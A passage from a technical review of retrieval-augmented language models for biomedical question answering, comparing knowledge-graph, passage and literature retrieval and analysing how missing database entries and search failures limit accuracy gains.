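Retrieval corrects 63% of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers (r) and spoils 12% of its right ones (s). For GPT-4o, r is 49% and s is 9%. The gain falls to zero when unaided accuracy, a, equals r/(r + s), which is about 85% for GPT-4o's rates. A model with those rates and an unaided accuracy of 90% would lose 3 points by using retrieval, because retrieval would have few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. A better model should be harder to mislead, which would lower s, but it needs a much lower s than a weak model to benefit at all.

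### Pruning the evidence, and why some answers got worse

BTE often returned far more triples than a question needed. Joy and Su ranked the sentences by similarity to the question and removed the lowest-ranked 10% to 90% in steps. The effect depended on the type of question.

On the gene questions, removing the lowest 10% left accuracy the same or slightly higher. For the metabolite questions, the results in the table use only the top fifth of the sentences, and both models still had at least 40 close matches with only the top tenth. Choosing the best cutoff on the same 201 questions slightly overstates the result, but the models did better with retrieval than without it at every cutoff.

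For the drug questions, by contrast, removing even 10–20% of the sentences reduced the already small benefit, and removing more than 40% nearly eliminated it, possibly because a sentence about the right drug need not resemble a question that names only a disease and a process. A fixed cutoff is therefore risky for a system that handles several types of question.

Joy and Su also examined every question from the three sets that GPT-4o mini did worse on with retrieval than without it. Most of these failures came from context dilution or from coverage gaps, where BTE lacked a link needed for the answer. A coverage gap can cause the model to miss a question it would answer correctly without retrieval, because the prompt then lists several other genes and the model picks one of them.

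Filtering errors, in which pruning removed the relevant sentence, were less common, as were near misses, such as chloramphenicol palmitate in place of chloramphenicol, the antibiotic it is derived from. The analysis leaves out questions that the model got wrong both times. The gene set had 146 of these, three times the number of spoiled answers, and coverage gaps may be more or less common among them.

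### Whether the questions favour the database

If DrugMechDB's curators took a mechanism from a source that BTE also searches, retrieval would return the fact on which the question was based. Coverage would then be high because the question and the retrieved fact came from the same source. Joy and Su list DrugBank, the Gene Ontology and the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database among BTE's sources, and curators of drug mechanisms might naturally consult all three. For the drug questions, they also kept only drugs with an identifier in DrugBank or in MeSH, a medical vocabulary.

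The researchers do not report how much the sources overlap or how often the retrieved triples included the right answer. They have published everything BTE returned, so another team could calculate the second figure. Until someone does, the 24.8 points are best read as the gain on questions that suit the database. A working scientist would probably see a smaller gain.

The answer key can inflate the gain in another way. A drug may act through several genes, but the key lists only one. An unaided model might name a different gene that a pharmacologist would accept, while a model given the database is more likely to name the one that curators consider most important. Part of the measured gain could therefore be closer agreement with curators, which is useful but doesn't necessarily make the answers more biologically accurate.

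### Results with SPOKE and UMLS

The 2024 tests by Soman and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they include three models of very different strength. The team wrote 311 true/false questions and 306 five-option multiple-choice questions, and had specialists review them. Most questions concerned links between diseases, genes and drugs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | True/false, unaided | True/false, with SPOKE | Multiple choice, unaided | Multiple choice, with SPOKE |
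|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89 | 94 | 31 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 95 | 63 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 95 | 68 | 74 |

The "71% boost" in the paper's abstract is Llama 2's 22-point gain on the multiple-choice questions, expressed relative to its unaided score. That score was not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so Llama 2 had the most room to improve. The questions came from databases other than SPOKE, but SPOKE merges 41 databases and may well contain many of the same links.

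With retrieval, GPT-4 scored 5 points lower than GPT-3.5, but with only 306 questions, that gap could easily be chance. Soman and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 followed the evidence more closely, though their statistics don't establish this. They drew 150 questions at random 1,000 times and compared the two sets of 1,000 scores as if each score were a new measurement, which makes almost any difference look significant. McNemar's test on the two models' answers would have been the right comparison.

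A developer can also train facts into a model instead of retrieving them. Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, using the same graph of 3.4 million concepts and 34.2 million relations from UMLS. They turned the graph into about 100 million words of text and used it to further train two older models, BERT and BioBERT, which had already learned from biomedical papers in BioBERT's case. For retrieval, they put part of the graph in Llama 3 8B's prompt. The test sets were 500 yes/no/maybe questions from PubMedQA about research findings and 140 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical competition.

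| Method | Base model | PubMedQA before | PubMedQA after | BioASQ before | BioASQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | BERT | 50.7 | 53.0 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| Continued training | BioBERT | 52.8 | 54.2 | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Retrieval | Llama 3 8B | 51.2 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Retrieval improved both scores, while training helped BERT on both sets but made BioBERT worse on BioASQ. This is weak evidence that retrieval is the better method, because the two methods used different base models. The gains are also small, since five points on 140 questions is a net gain of seven answers. If retrieval corrected 14 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, for example, McNemar's statistic would be 49/21, or 2.3, which is well within the range of chance. Klila and colleagues do not report how many answers changed in each direction.

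Their main example, which asks whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis, raises a further doubt. Llama answered "no" without retrieval. When given a retrieved path that linked ibudilast to multiple sclerosis through "CTRP Terminology", it changed its answer to "yes", which matches the answer key. But the path shows only that a list of medical terms includes both names, and it would be the same if the drug were useless or harmful. Evidence like this may make a model more inclined to say "yes", which raises its score on any test where most answers are "yes".

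### Graphs compared with text

Tests that compare graph retrieval only against no retrieval can't show whether ordinary passages would have worked as well. In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared passage retrieval with seven graph methods on two collections, medical treatment guidelines and pre-20th-century novels, using GPT-4o mini to write the answers. The graph methods built their graphs from the same documents that passage retrieval used, so the comparison tests how best to organise the information, not the value of a curated database.

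The table shows accuracy on the medical questions. The passage method includes reranking, a second step that reorders the search results by relevance. HippoRAG2 was the most consistent graph method.

| Task | Passages | HippoRAG2 | Graph methods that beat passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single fact | 64.7 | 66.3 | 1 of 7 |
| Connecting several facts | 58.6 | 62.0 | 3 of 7 |
| Summarising | 65.8 | 63.1 | 1 of 7 |
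| Open-ended writing | 60.6 | 68.1 | 6 of 7 |

On questions that required connecting facts, HippoRAG2's lead was much larger for the novels, at 53.4% to 42.9%. This is probably because passage retrieval found only 64% of the necessary evidence in the novels, compared with 86% in the guidelines. A graph is most useful when the relevant facts are far apart and a search for similar wording misses some of them.

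Finding more evidence did not guarantee better answers. The original HippoRAG found 88% of the evidence for these questions about the novels, compared with 70% for HippoRAG2, but it answered only 38.5% of the questions correctly, fewer than passage retrieval did. The text it retrieved was also much less relevant on average, which suggests that irrelevant text diluted the evidence in the prompt.

The methods that used the most tokens were not the most accurate. On the medical questions, passage retrieval used an average of 954 tokens and HippoRAG2 used 1,020, while the other graph methods used from about 3,500 to more than 300,000.

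Han (2025) also found in *RAG vs. GraphRAG* that each approach has its own strengths. Xiang and colleagues cite that study as finding graph retrieval 13.4% less accurate than passage retrieval on Natural Questions, which tests general knowledge. They also cite a 4.5% improvement from graph retrieval on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Passage retrieval is therefore a sensible default for single facts, and graph retrieval is worth the extra work only if it improves accuracy enough on questions that connect several facts.

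### Searching the medical literature

Retrieval from papers and textbooks can add little accuracy on medical questions. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten question sets, using four search methods and four document collections. With retrieval, the prompt included the five best documents. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical examinations.

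| Model | Unaided | PubMed abstracts | Medical textbooks | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 |

All three small models did worse with documents from any of the collections than with no documents. Yahoo Answers, a website where anyone could answer questions, led to higher accuracy than PubMed, a collection of research abstracts, or came within a point of it. If the retrieved documents had often contained the deciding fact, PubMed should have beaten Yahoo Answers. More likely, the documents mostly repeated what the models already knew or distracted them.

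The choice of search method made little difference. MedCPT, an embedding method trained on PubMed searches, did not consistently beat BM25, a standard keyword search. In a separate test, Mistral's accuracy declined steadily as the prompt grew beyond three documents, and fell to 51% with 25 or more.

On seven sets of open-ended questions, retrieval raised the average ROUGE-L score by at most 1.2 points. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The gain was larger on BioASQ, whose questions biomedical experts write from PubMed papers. Adding PubMed abstracts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score there from 21.7 to 27.4. Retrieval helped most where the collection was likely to contain the source of the answer. However, ROUGE-L doesn't measure factual accuracy, and part of the rise may reflect wording copied from the abstracts.

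Nourbakhsh and colleagues also selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found enough evidence to answer. Keyword search raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 41% to 66% but lowered Qwen2.5 72B's from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed 20 unrelated documents into the results, accuracy fell to 26% for Llama and 25% for Qwen. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so the unrelated documents may have led the models to answer "maybe" too often or to give no valid answer.

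The paper concludes that the main obstacle is the models' poor use of evidence, but acknowledges that it did not measure this directly. Qwen's results support that conclusion. Llama's 25-point gain suggests that, for some models, finding the right documents and leaving out the rest matters just as much.

### Questions whose source the search cannot find

DeepER-Med did very well on BioMaze partly because a PubMed search could find the papers behind the questions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, removed that advantage by limiting the PubMed search to papers published before those behind the questions. A model wrote the questions and answers from the abstracts of biology papers that appeared in December 2025 and January 2026, about 4,000 for each month. The tested models had to work out a new finding from what scientists already knew,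 and a model graded their answers from 1 to 5.

A simple search did not significantly improve GPT-5 Mini's accuracy. Yang and colleagues think this is because the results largely repeated what the model had learned in training. GPT-5 Mini did better when it could alternate between reasoning and searching, or when several copies of it divided up the work, but it still scored lower than GPT-5.2 did unaided. GPT-5.2 also improved with these methods on a sample of 1,000 questions. The methods also give the model more chances to reason, so the gains may not come from retrieval.

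Many of these questions have answers that cannot be found in any earlier paper. One asks how the plant compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. A model suggested several general mechanisms, including suppression of a protective pathway controlled by the protein NRF2. According to the new paper, brusatol binds to an enzyme called P4HA2 and triggers its breakdown, which leads to further effects. The test therefore gives a rough lower bound on the value of retrieval, while questions written from a database give something close to an upper bound.

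All these tests call for a single finding or a short answer. Systems such as the one described in *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) have the broader purpose of synthesising the scientific literature. Retrieval can be valuable there even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because readers can check the claims against the citations.

### What predicts a gain

When a program does the searching, stronger models tend to gain less. The next table compares models on the same questions. The last column divides the gain by the error rate without retrieval, because a better model has fewer errors to correct.

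| Questions | Model | Unaided accuracy | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneTuring | GPT-4o mini | 33% | 44 | 66% |
| GeneTuring | GPT-4o | 56% | 24 | 55% |
| Drug mechanisms | GPT-4o mini | 51.0% | 24.8 | 51% |
| Drug mechanisms | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 8.8 | 29% |
| SPOKE multiple choice | Llama 2 13B | 31% | 22 | 32% |
| SPOKE multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | 63% | 16 | 43% |
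| SPOKE multiple choice | GPT-4 | 68% | 6 | 19% |

In each set, retrieval added the fewest points to the strongest model and also corrected the smallest share of its errors. The questions a strong model gets wrong are probably harder or more obscure ones, which the database is also less likely to cover. BTE-RAG narrowed the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from 19 points on one set and 23 on the other to at most 3 on both. When both models have the same evidence, its quality seems to matter more than the difference between the models.

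On the medical examinations, however, the small models lost the most accuracy, even though they had the most room to improve. Weak models are also easier to distract, so although they gain the most from a few relevant facts, a page of marginally relevant ones also lowers their accuracy the most.

The pattern can also reverse when the model has to search the database itself. Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, had five models either answer from memory or write database queries for five graphs about drugs, genes and the brain. The table shows the percentage-point change in exactly correct answers.

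| Model | Queries that returned the right result | One hop | Several hops | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | +3 | +8 | +7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 86% | +2 | +4 | +5 |
| Llama 3 | 72% | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Qwen | 70% | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| BioGPT | 63% | +2 | +5 | +4 |

GPT-5.1 gained the most on the harder questions because it wrote the best queries. Llama 3 and Qwen wrote queries that usually ran but often returned the wrong result, so access to the graphs didn't improve their accuracy on those questions. BioGPT, a small biomedical model, wrote the worst queries but still gained 4 to 5 points.

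These figures call for caution. The benchmark has only 150 questions, 70 of them with several hops, so GPT-5.1's 8-point gain on those 70 amounts to about six answers. Sarabadani and colleagues defined the correct answers by running their own queries on the same graphs, so the graphs were certain to contain every answer. Some scores are also hard to explain. A score of 95% on 50 questions would mean 47.5 correct answers, unless it is an average over several runs. GPT-5.1 also supposedly matched 92% of the one-hop answers exactly without seeing the graphs, which suggests that the questions were easy or the marking was lenient.

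Retrieval should help more with rarer facts, since unaided models recall them poorly. The evidence here is consistent with this but indirect, because none of these tests grouped its questions by how often the facts appear in print. GPT-4o mini's largest gain was on GeneTuring, where it answered only a third of the questions correctly without retrieval, while retrieval hardly helped with the general public's questions about everyday health. An obscure fact is also more likely to be missing from the database, so the gain may be greatest for facts that are rare in general text but well documented in specialist sources.

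Each additional hop in a question lowers unaided accuracy, which leaves more errors for retrieval to correct, but it also gives the search more links to find. The graphs of Xiang and colleagues had a clearer advantage when a question required several facts, and PathSeeker's gains were on questions about interventions. However, BTE-RAG's one-hop searches hardly changed accuracy on questions that linked a disease, a process and a drug. More hops therefore increase the possible gain, but how much of it a system achieves depends on its search method.

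The origin of the questions may matter more than any of these factors. Most gains of 20 points or more came from questions that researchers had written from databases of genes, drugs and diseases. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B's 25-point gain on PubMedQA, in a test limited to questions for which the search had found enough evidence. On other questions from papers and examinations, retrieval usually changed accuracy by a few points in either direction. Database questions use standard names and concern relations that databases record, and at least one database contains each answer. In *A retrieval-augmented knowledge mining method with deep thinking LLMs for biomedical research*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise report 25% better answers than earlier retrieval methods, but they generated the questions from a graph of the same papers that the system searched.

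The two groups of tests also used different models and search methods, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. But the exceptions suggest that the gain from retrieval depends on whether the source contains the answer. The questions in BioASQ and PubMedQA come from papers, and PubMed abstracts helped the Llama models on both. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to keep the questions the same and remove facts from the database.

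GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these comparisons, so none of them includes the strongest models of late 2026. If the trend continues, those models will gain little on well-known biology when a program adds facts to the prompt, and more when they can direct a search for facts they don't know. Small gains will also be harder to measure. If retrieval corrects 5% of all answers and makes another 3% wrong, a test needs about 770 questions, more than five times as many as the five-graph benchmark has, before McNemar's statistic is likely to reach 3.84.

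## Why missing entries limit the gain

Comparisons of retrieval often change the questions, the model and the search method at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain depends on what the database contains. Some researchers have isolated the effect of the database's contents by deleting facts from a knowledge graph and asking the same questions again. A simple formula for accuracy helps interpret their results.

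### A formula for accuracy

The formula is an illustration rather than a published result, and its figures are invented. It uses four quantities:

- c is coverage, the share of questions for which the database holds every needed fact.
- r is the share of covered questions for which the search brings all those facts into the prompt.
- u is accuracy when the needed facts are in the prompt.
- w is accuracy when they are not.

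The facts reach the prompt for a share c·r of the questions, so

accuracy = c·r·u + (1 − c·r)·w

If a failed search leaves the language model no better or worse off than an unaided one, w is also the baseline, and

gain = c·r·(u − w)

In the table's starting case, the database covers 60% of the questions, and the search succeeds for 80% of those. The language model answers 90% of questions correctly with the facts and 55% without them.

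| Change | c | r | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 16.8 |
| Perfect search | 0.60 | 1.00 | 76.0% | 21.0 |
| Higher coverage | 0.90 | 0.80 | 80.2% | 25.2 |
| Both | 0.90 | 1.00 | 86.5% | 31.5 |

A perfect search adds only 4.2 points, because the database lacks some of the facts needed for 40% of the questions. Raising coverage from 60% to 90% without changing the search adds twice as much. At 60% coverage, even a perfect search and a language model that never misused a fact would reach only 82%.

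Coverage limits the gain from retrieval to at most c(u − w), but it does not limit accuracy itself. A language model that could answer 85% of these questions from memory would beat the 76% in the table without a database, though retrieval could then add little.

A team can estimate this limit before it builds a search system. It can measure c with an audit, w by asking the questions without retrieval, and u by asking them with oracle evidence. If c(u − w) is only 3 points, a better search method won't help much. In the starting case, one more point of coverage adds 0.28 points of accuracy, while one more point of search success adds 0.21. If raising either by a point takes the same effort, it is always better to raise the lower of c and r.

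### How gaps compound along a path

Coverage falls quickly as questions require more links. If each link is in the database with probability p, independently of the others, a path of L links is complete with probability p^L.

| Share of links present | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

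A database with 90% of all links would therefore contain all four links in a route like the one from hormone H to gene G only about two-thirds of the time. To cover 90% of four-link questions, it would need 97.4% of the links.

Gaps in real databases are not independent, because scientists study some genes far more than others. When the missing links are concentrated in little-studied pathways, the other pathways are more likely to be complete, so coverage is higher than p^L. At the extreme, a database that lacked every link in a tenth of its pathways and none in the rest would cover 90% of questions of any length, but the questions it didn't cover would all concern those little-studied pathways.

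When two entities are connected by more than one route, simple questions become easier to cover but questions about interventions become harder. Suppose two separate four-link routes are each complete 66% of the time. One complete route is enough to answer "Can hormone H affect gene G?", and at least one is complete 88% of the time. A question about an intervention usually requires both routes, because the second may keep the gene active when a drug blocks the first. Both are complete only 43% of the time.

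### Memory and distraction

The formula assumes that the language model, without retrieval, is equally accurate on facts the database covers and facts it doesn't. But databases are usually most complete for well-studied genes, and Huang and colleagues found that models also do best on these genes.

Suppose unaided accuracy is still 55% overall, but 70% on covered questions and 32.5% on uncovered ones. With the other starting figures unchanged, the gain drops from 16.8 points to 9.6. But new entries become more valuable, because they cover questions that the model usually gets wrong unaided. Raising coverage from 60% to 90% adds 13.8 points instead of 8.4, as long as the search and the model work as well on obscure facts as on familiar ones.

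*Think Before You Link* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a related task, matching names in text to database entries. Adding keyword search results lowered one model's accuracy by 4.9% on the full test set but raised it by 8.1% to 12.6% on groups of rare entities.

A model can also make up for a missing entry by recalling the fact from memory, but Calderon and colleagues found that models recall rare facts least reliably. Rare facts are also the ones a database is most likely to lack.

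The formula's other weak assumption is that incomplete evidence does no harm. In BTE-RAG, incomplete evidence from coverage gaps sometimes led GPT-4o mini away from the right answer. If this lowers accuracy from 55% to 45% whenever the needed facts are missing, overall accuracy falls from 71.8% to 66.6%. With coverage of only 25%, overall accuracy would be 54%, one point lower than without retrieval.

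### Deleting the facts a question needs

In *Generate-on-Graph*, Xu, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether an incomplete graph can be worse than none. They took 1,000 questions each from WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of general-knowledge questions based on the Freebase graph. Most WebQSP questions need one hop, while CWQ questions can need up to four. For each question, the researchers deleted each triple on the correct path with a fixed probability. They also deleted any other relation between the same two entities, which removed the easiest alternative paths.

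The table shows the percentage of questions that Think-on-Graph, the beam-search method, answered correctly with GPT-3.5. The last row gives the range for GPT-3.5 without a graph across three prompting methods: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and taking the most common of several step-by-step answers.

| Needed triples deleted | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 40.5 | 70.3 |
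| 40% | 37.9 | 61.4 |
| 60% | 33.7 | 60.6 |
| 80% | 31.4 | 55.9 |
| No graph | 37.6–45.4 | 61.1–63.3 |

Xu and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that Think-on-Graph did worse than no graph once 40% of the needed triples were deleted. On CWQ, it scored 0.9 points below step-by-step reasoning, or about nine questions, and slightly above direct answering. On WebQSP, they report both 61.4% and 63.4% for the same test, and the higher figure is just above all the scores without a graph. The evidence is much clearer at 80% deletion, where Think-on-Graph scored 5 to 14 points below every score without a graph. A badly incomplete graph can therefore make answers worse, at least with a method that relies on what it finds in the graph. About 70% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers came directly from the paths it had explored, and fewer than 10% combined those paths with the model's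 memory.

Scores fell the most for methods that translate a question into a database query. ChatKBQA, which uses a model trained to write such queries, fell from 76.5% to 39.3% on CWQ and from 78.1% to 49.5% on WebQSP when 40% of the needed triples were missing. Its queries don't adapt to what the graph contains, so a correct query finds nothing if the graph lacks one of the links it uses.

Generate-on-Graph, the researchers' own system, lets the language model propose missing facts as it searches. They also ran it without a graph, so we can see how much of the gain from the graph remained after the deletions. The table gives the gain over the run without a graph, in percentage points.

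| Model | CWQ, complete graph | CWQ, 40% deleted | WebQSP, complete graph | WebQSP, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.9 | 5.5 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 16.3 | 2.2 | 12.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 19.6 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 4.6 |

Deleting 40% of the needed triples removed 67% to 89% of the gain on CWQ and 45% to 75% on WebQSP. Compounding would produce losses above 40%, since a one-link path survives such a deletion 60% of the time, a two-link path 36% and a four-link path 13%. The comparison is only rough, because many questions have several correct answers and a system needs to name only one of them.

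These models are now old, but researchers still use the same deletions. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), for example, applies them at the 20% and 40% levels to test systems built on Qwen2.5 7B. A better language model is unlikely to remove the problem. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) found that a method for recovering missing links kept its advantage across several language models, and concluded that stronger models alone do not make up for missing evidence.

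### Random deletions and broken paths

Zhou and colleagues used milder deletions in their comparison of three graph methods. In one test, they removed 5%, 10% or 20% of all triples at random. In another, they removed a single triple from one of the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the answer. The table shows accuracy on WebQSP, measured as the average percentage of a question's correct answers that a system named.

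| Method | Complete graph | 20% removed at random | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| Think-on-Graph | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |

An incomplete graph was still better than none in every test, including those on CWQ. With a fifth of the graph removed, the three methods kept 73% to 89% of their gain on WebQSP. Removing one triple from a relevant path reduced the gain more, and Think-on-Graph kept only 38% of its gain. These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because breaking one path leaves many more questions answerable than deleting most of the needed triples.

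Some of that loss was avoidable, because the graph often still contained other facts that led to the answer. One question was which country Justin Bieber was born in. After the researchers removed the triple that gave his nationality as Canadian, the graph still showed that he was born in London, Ontario, and that this London is in Canada. None of the methods answered correctly; RoG gave the city and G-Retriever gave the province.

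A larger random deletion can eliminate the gain. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes SPLIT-RAG, which divides a graph into regions and assigns a separate search agent to each. On WebQSP, the system named at least one correct answer for 92.8% of questions with the complete graph. This share fell to 84.5% with 10% of the links removed, 72.3% with 30% removed and 59.2% with 50% removed. Llama 3 8B also scored 59.2% with no graph.

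Compounding alone would not have such a large effect. WebQSP questions need at most two links, so between a quarter and a half of the paths should survive a 50% deletion and preserve some of the gain. Distraction by incomplete evidence may account for the rest of the effect. Deleting links before the system divided the graph may also have produced worse regions to search. The baseline is also slightly uncertain because SPLIT-RAG used the newer Llama 3.1 8B to write its answers.

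### When the answer can still be inferred

Randomly deleting facts from a knowledge graph can make a question impossible to answer from that graph. When that happens, we can learn little from a lower score about how well a system copes with gaps. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRINK, a benchmark that avoids this problem by deleting only facts that other facts in the graph imply.

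1. A program searches the graph for rules that often hold. One such rule is that if X has the parent Z and Z has the child Y, then X and Y are siblings.
2. It finds cases where the graph contains both the conclusion and the facts that support it.
3. It deletes the conclusion and keeps the supporting facts.
4. GPT-4 writes a question about the deleted fact.

The benchmark has about 42,000 questions on three graphs, one of invented families and two of general knowledge. In the main tests, random numbers replace all entity names, so a language model can't answer from memory.

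All six graph methods in the main comparison found the deleted answers less often than they had with the complete graph. The clearest published figures are for Generate-on-Graph, which the researchers tested separately. It named these answers 58% of the time with the complete family graph, but only 16% of the time after the deletion. On the smaller general-knowledge graph, the figure fell from 26% to 5%. The system was designed for incomplete graphs, but it fills gaps from the language model's memory, which is useless when numbers replace the entities' names. When the researchers restored the names, the methods in the main comparison scored much higher, probably because their models could then draw on memory.

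In about 70% of the failures, the system retrieved no path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved one but still answered incorrectly. With both the path and the rule in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 90% to 94% of the questions correctly, depending on the graph.

These results show another weakness in the formula, which treats coverage and search success as separate. Every BRINK question still counts as covered after the deletion because the graph contains enough facts to infer the answer. But the search now has to find two or three links instead of one, so r falls. A missing entry can therefore reduce accuracy even when other entries imply the same fact.

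The answers to some of the questions don't strictly follow from the supporting facts. The program accepted rules that held in as few as 30% of the cases where they applied, although an incomplete graph makes a rule look less reliable than it is. In one question, the system has to work out a Nokia phone's series from the phone's successor and the successor's series. The answer is a reasonable guess, but a cautious system might decline to give it. GPT-4o had the rule in its prompt when it scored 90% or more, so a system given only the path would probably score lower.

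### Which missing facts matter most

*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the position of a missing fact affects how much performance drops. The study tested 13 systems on 1,050 general-knowledge questions, each with a small graph of supporting facts. For every question, the researchers removed up to 30% of the graph's links in several ways and compared the answers with those from the complete graph.

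The score is F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the system gives. The table shows how many points six of the systems lost, so a negative number is an improvement. The two Qwen models received the facts in a prompt, while NSM is an older neural network trained on complete graphs.

| System | F1, complete graph | Links removed at random | Links near the question's entities | Links near the answer |
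|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| NSM | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 10.3 |

Removing links near the answer hurt all 13 systems more than any other change, lowering their scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing links near the question's entities lowered scores by at most 4.2 points and improved five systems, most likely because it removed distracting facts. A high score with the complete graph did not guarantee a small loss when links were missing. Qwen2.5 7B had the second-highest score with all the facts but lost the most when those near the answer were removed.

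The losses also depended on how much other evidence was available. Averaged over the four models that received the facts in a prompt, removing links near the answer lowered scores by 26.7 points when the supporting graph was small but only 7.4 when it was large, probably because larger graphs offer more alternative routes to the answer. Scores fell by 30.2 points on questions with several correct answers, compared with 14.4 on questions with one.

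The experiment's design explains part of the difference between the two positions. The prompts contained only the remaining links, so removing every link to an answer also removed its name, and the model could then produce it only from memory. Links in the "near the question" group were defined as ones that don't touch an answer, so removing them never removed an answer's name. Some questions may also have had too few of these links to reach the 30% target, in which case the researchers removed less evidence.

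The finding that links near the question matter little may not apply to cell pathways. If a question asks for a city's time zone and the prompt mentions only one time zone, a model can guess the answer without the links that connect the city to it. The first link of the invented pathway, (hormone H, activates, receptor R), is also near the question. Without it, a model could still guess that the hormone affects gene G, but could not determine whether it raises or lowers the gene's activity, because that depends on whether each link in the pathway activates or inhibits the next.

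### From general knowledge to scientific databases

The experiments so far all used general-knowledge or invented graphs and artificial deletions, and biomedical evidence is scarcer. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, combined hospital records with PrimeKG for questions that require both, such as whether a drug is unsuitable given a patient's laboratory results. In a test with five candidate answers, their system ranked the right one first 57.5% of the time. When the researchers deleted the one relation that contained the answer, performance was no better than without any knowledge from the graph. This agrees with the formula's assumption that a question without its key fact falls back to w.

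In a second test, a program fact-checked medical statements by comparing them with the UMLS graph. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that performance worsened when 20% of the entities and all their links were removed, and also when false links were added, but not when only 20% of the links were removed. UMLS may contain enough alternative links to make up for random losses, while removing an entity eliminates all the routes through it.

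Neither test measures how much the real gaps in a pathway database reduce accuracy. Random deletion removes well-known and obscure facts alike, whereas the gaps in a curated database tend to involve recent findings and little-studied genes. Language models are also least likely to supply these facts themselves, so a real gap may reduce accuracy more than a random one. IKGWQ, one of the test sets used in *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026), is more realistic because its questions are built from facts too new for an outdated graph, though gaps also have other causes.

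Pathway graphs may also have fewer alternative routes around a missing link. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the entity named in a typical WebQSP question still had more than 400 neighbours after the deletions, and the entity in a typical CWQ question had about 27. In the KEGG graph that Zhao and colleagues built for PathSeeker, an average entry has between three and four links. If the results for small graphs in MissDiag carry over, a missing link should harm answers more in pathway graphs.

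The most serious difference is that a gap in a pathway can go unnoticed. When a city's time zone is missing, the system can only guess or give no answer. But suppose hormone H also suppresses gene G through a second branch that the database lacks. The four known triples still form a complete path, and the model will answer, citing every step, that the hormone raises the gene's activity. The deletion experiments don't test for this, because the answers to their questions are names rather than the net effect of several branches.

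Successive releases of a curated database would allow a more realistic test. Researchers could write questions about pathways that Reactome's curators have recently added or corrected, then run the same system with the releases from before and after the change. The difference in accuracy would show how much a real gap lowers performance, and a third run without retrieval would show whether the older release helped at all.

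## How search and browsing failures add omissions

A search can easily miss a fact that the database contains. Zhao and colleagues blamed PathSeeker's omissions on both missed facts and gaps in the database, but they did not count how often each was the cause. Other researchers have isolated search failures by using a fixed collection of documents that contains every answer. Most of their questions concern general knowledge, but the same approach can trace a wrong answer about a cell pathway to its cause.

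### How a stored fact fails to reach the prompt

A search can fail if the question and the database use different names. *EMBL AI Librarian* notes that a search for "ALS" may miss a record indexed under "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis", the disease's full name.

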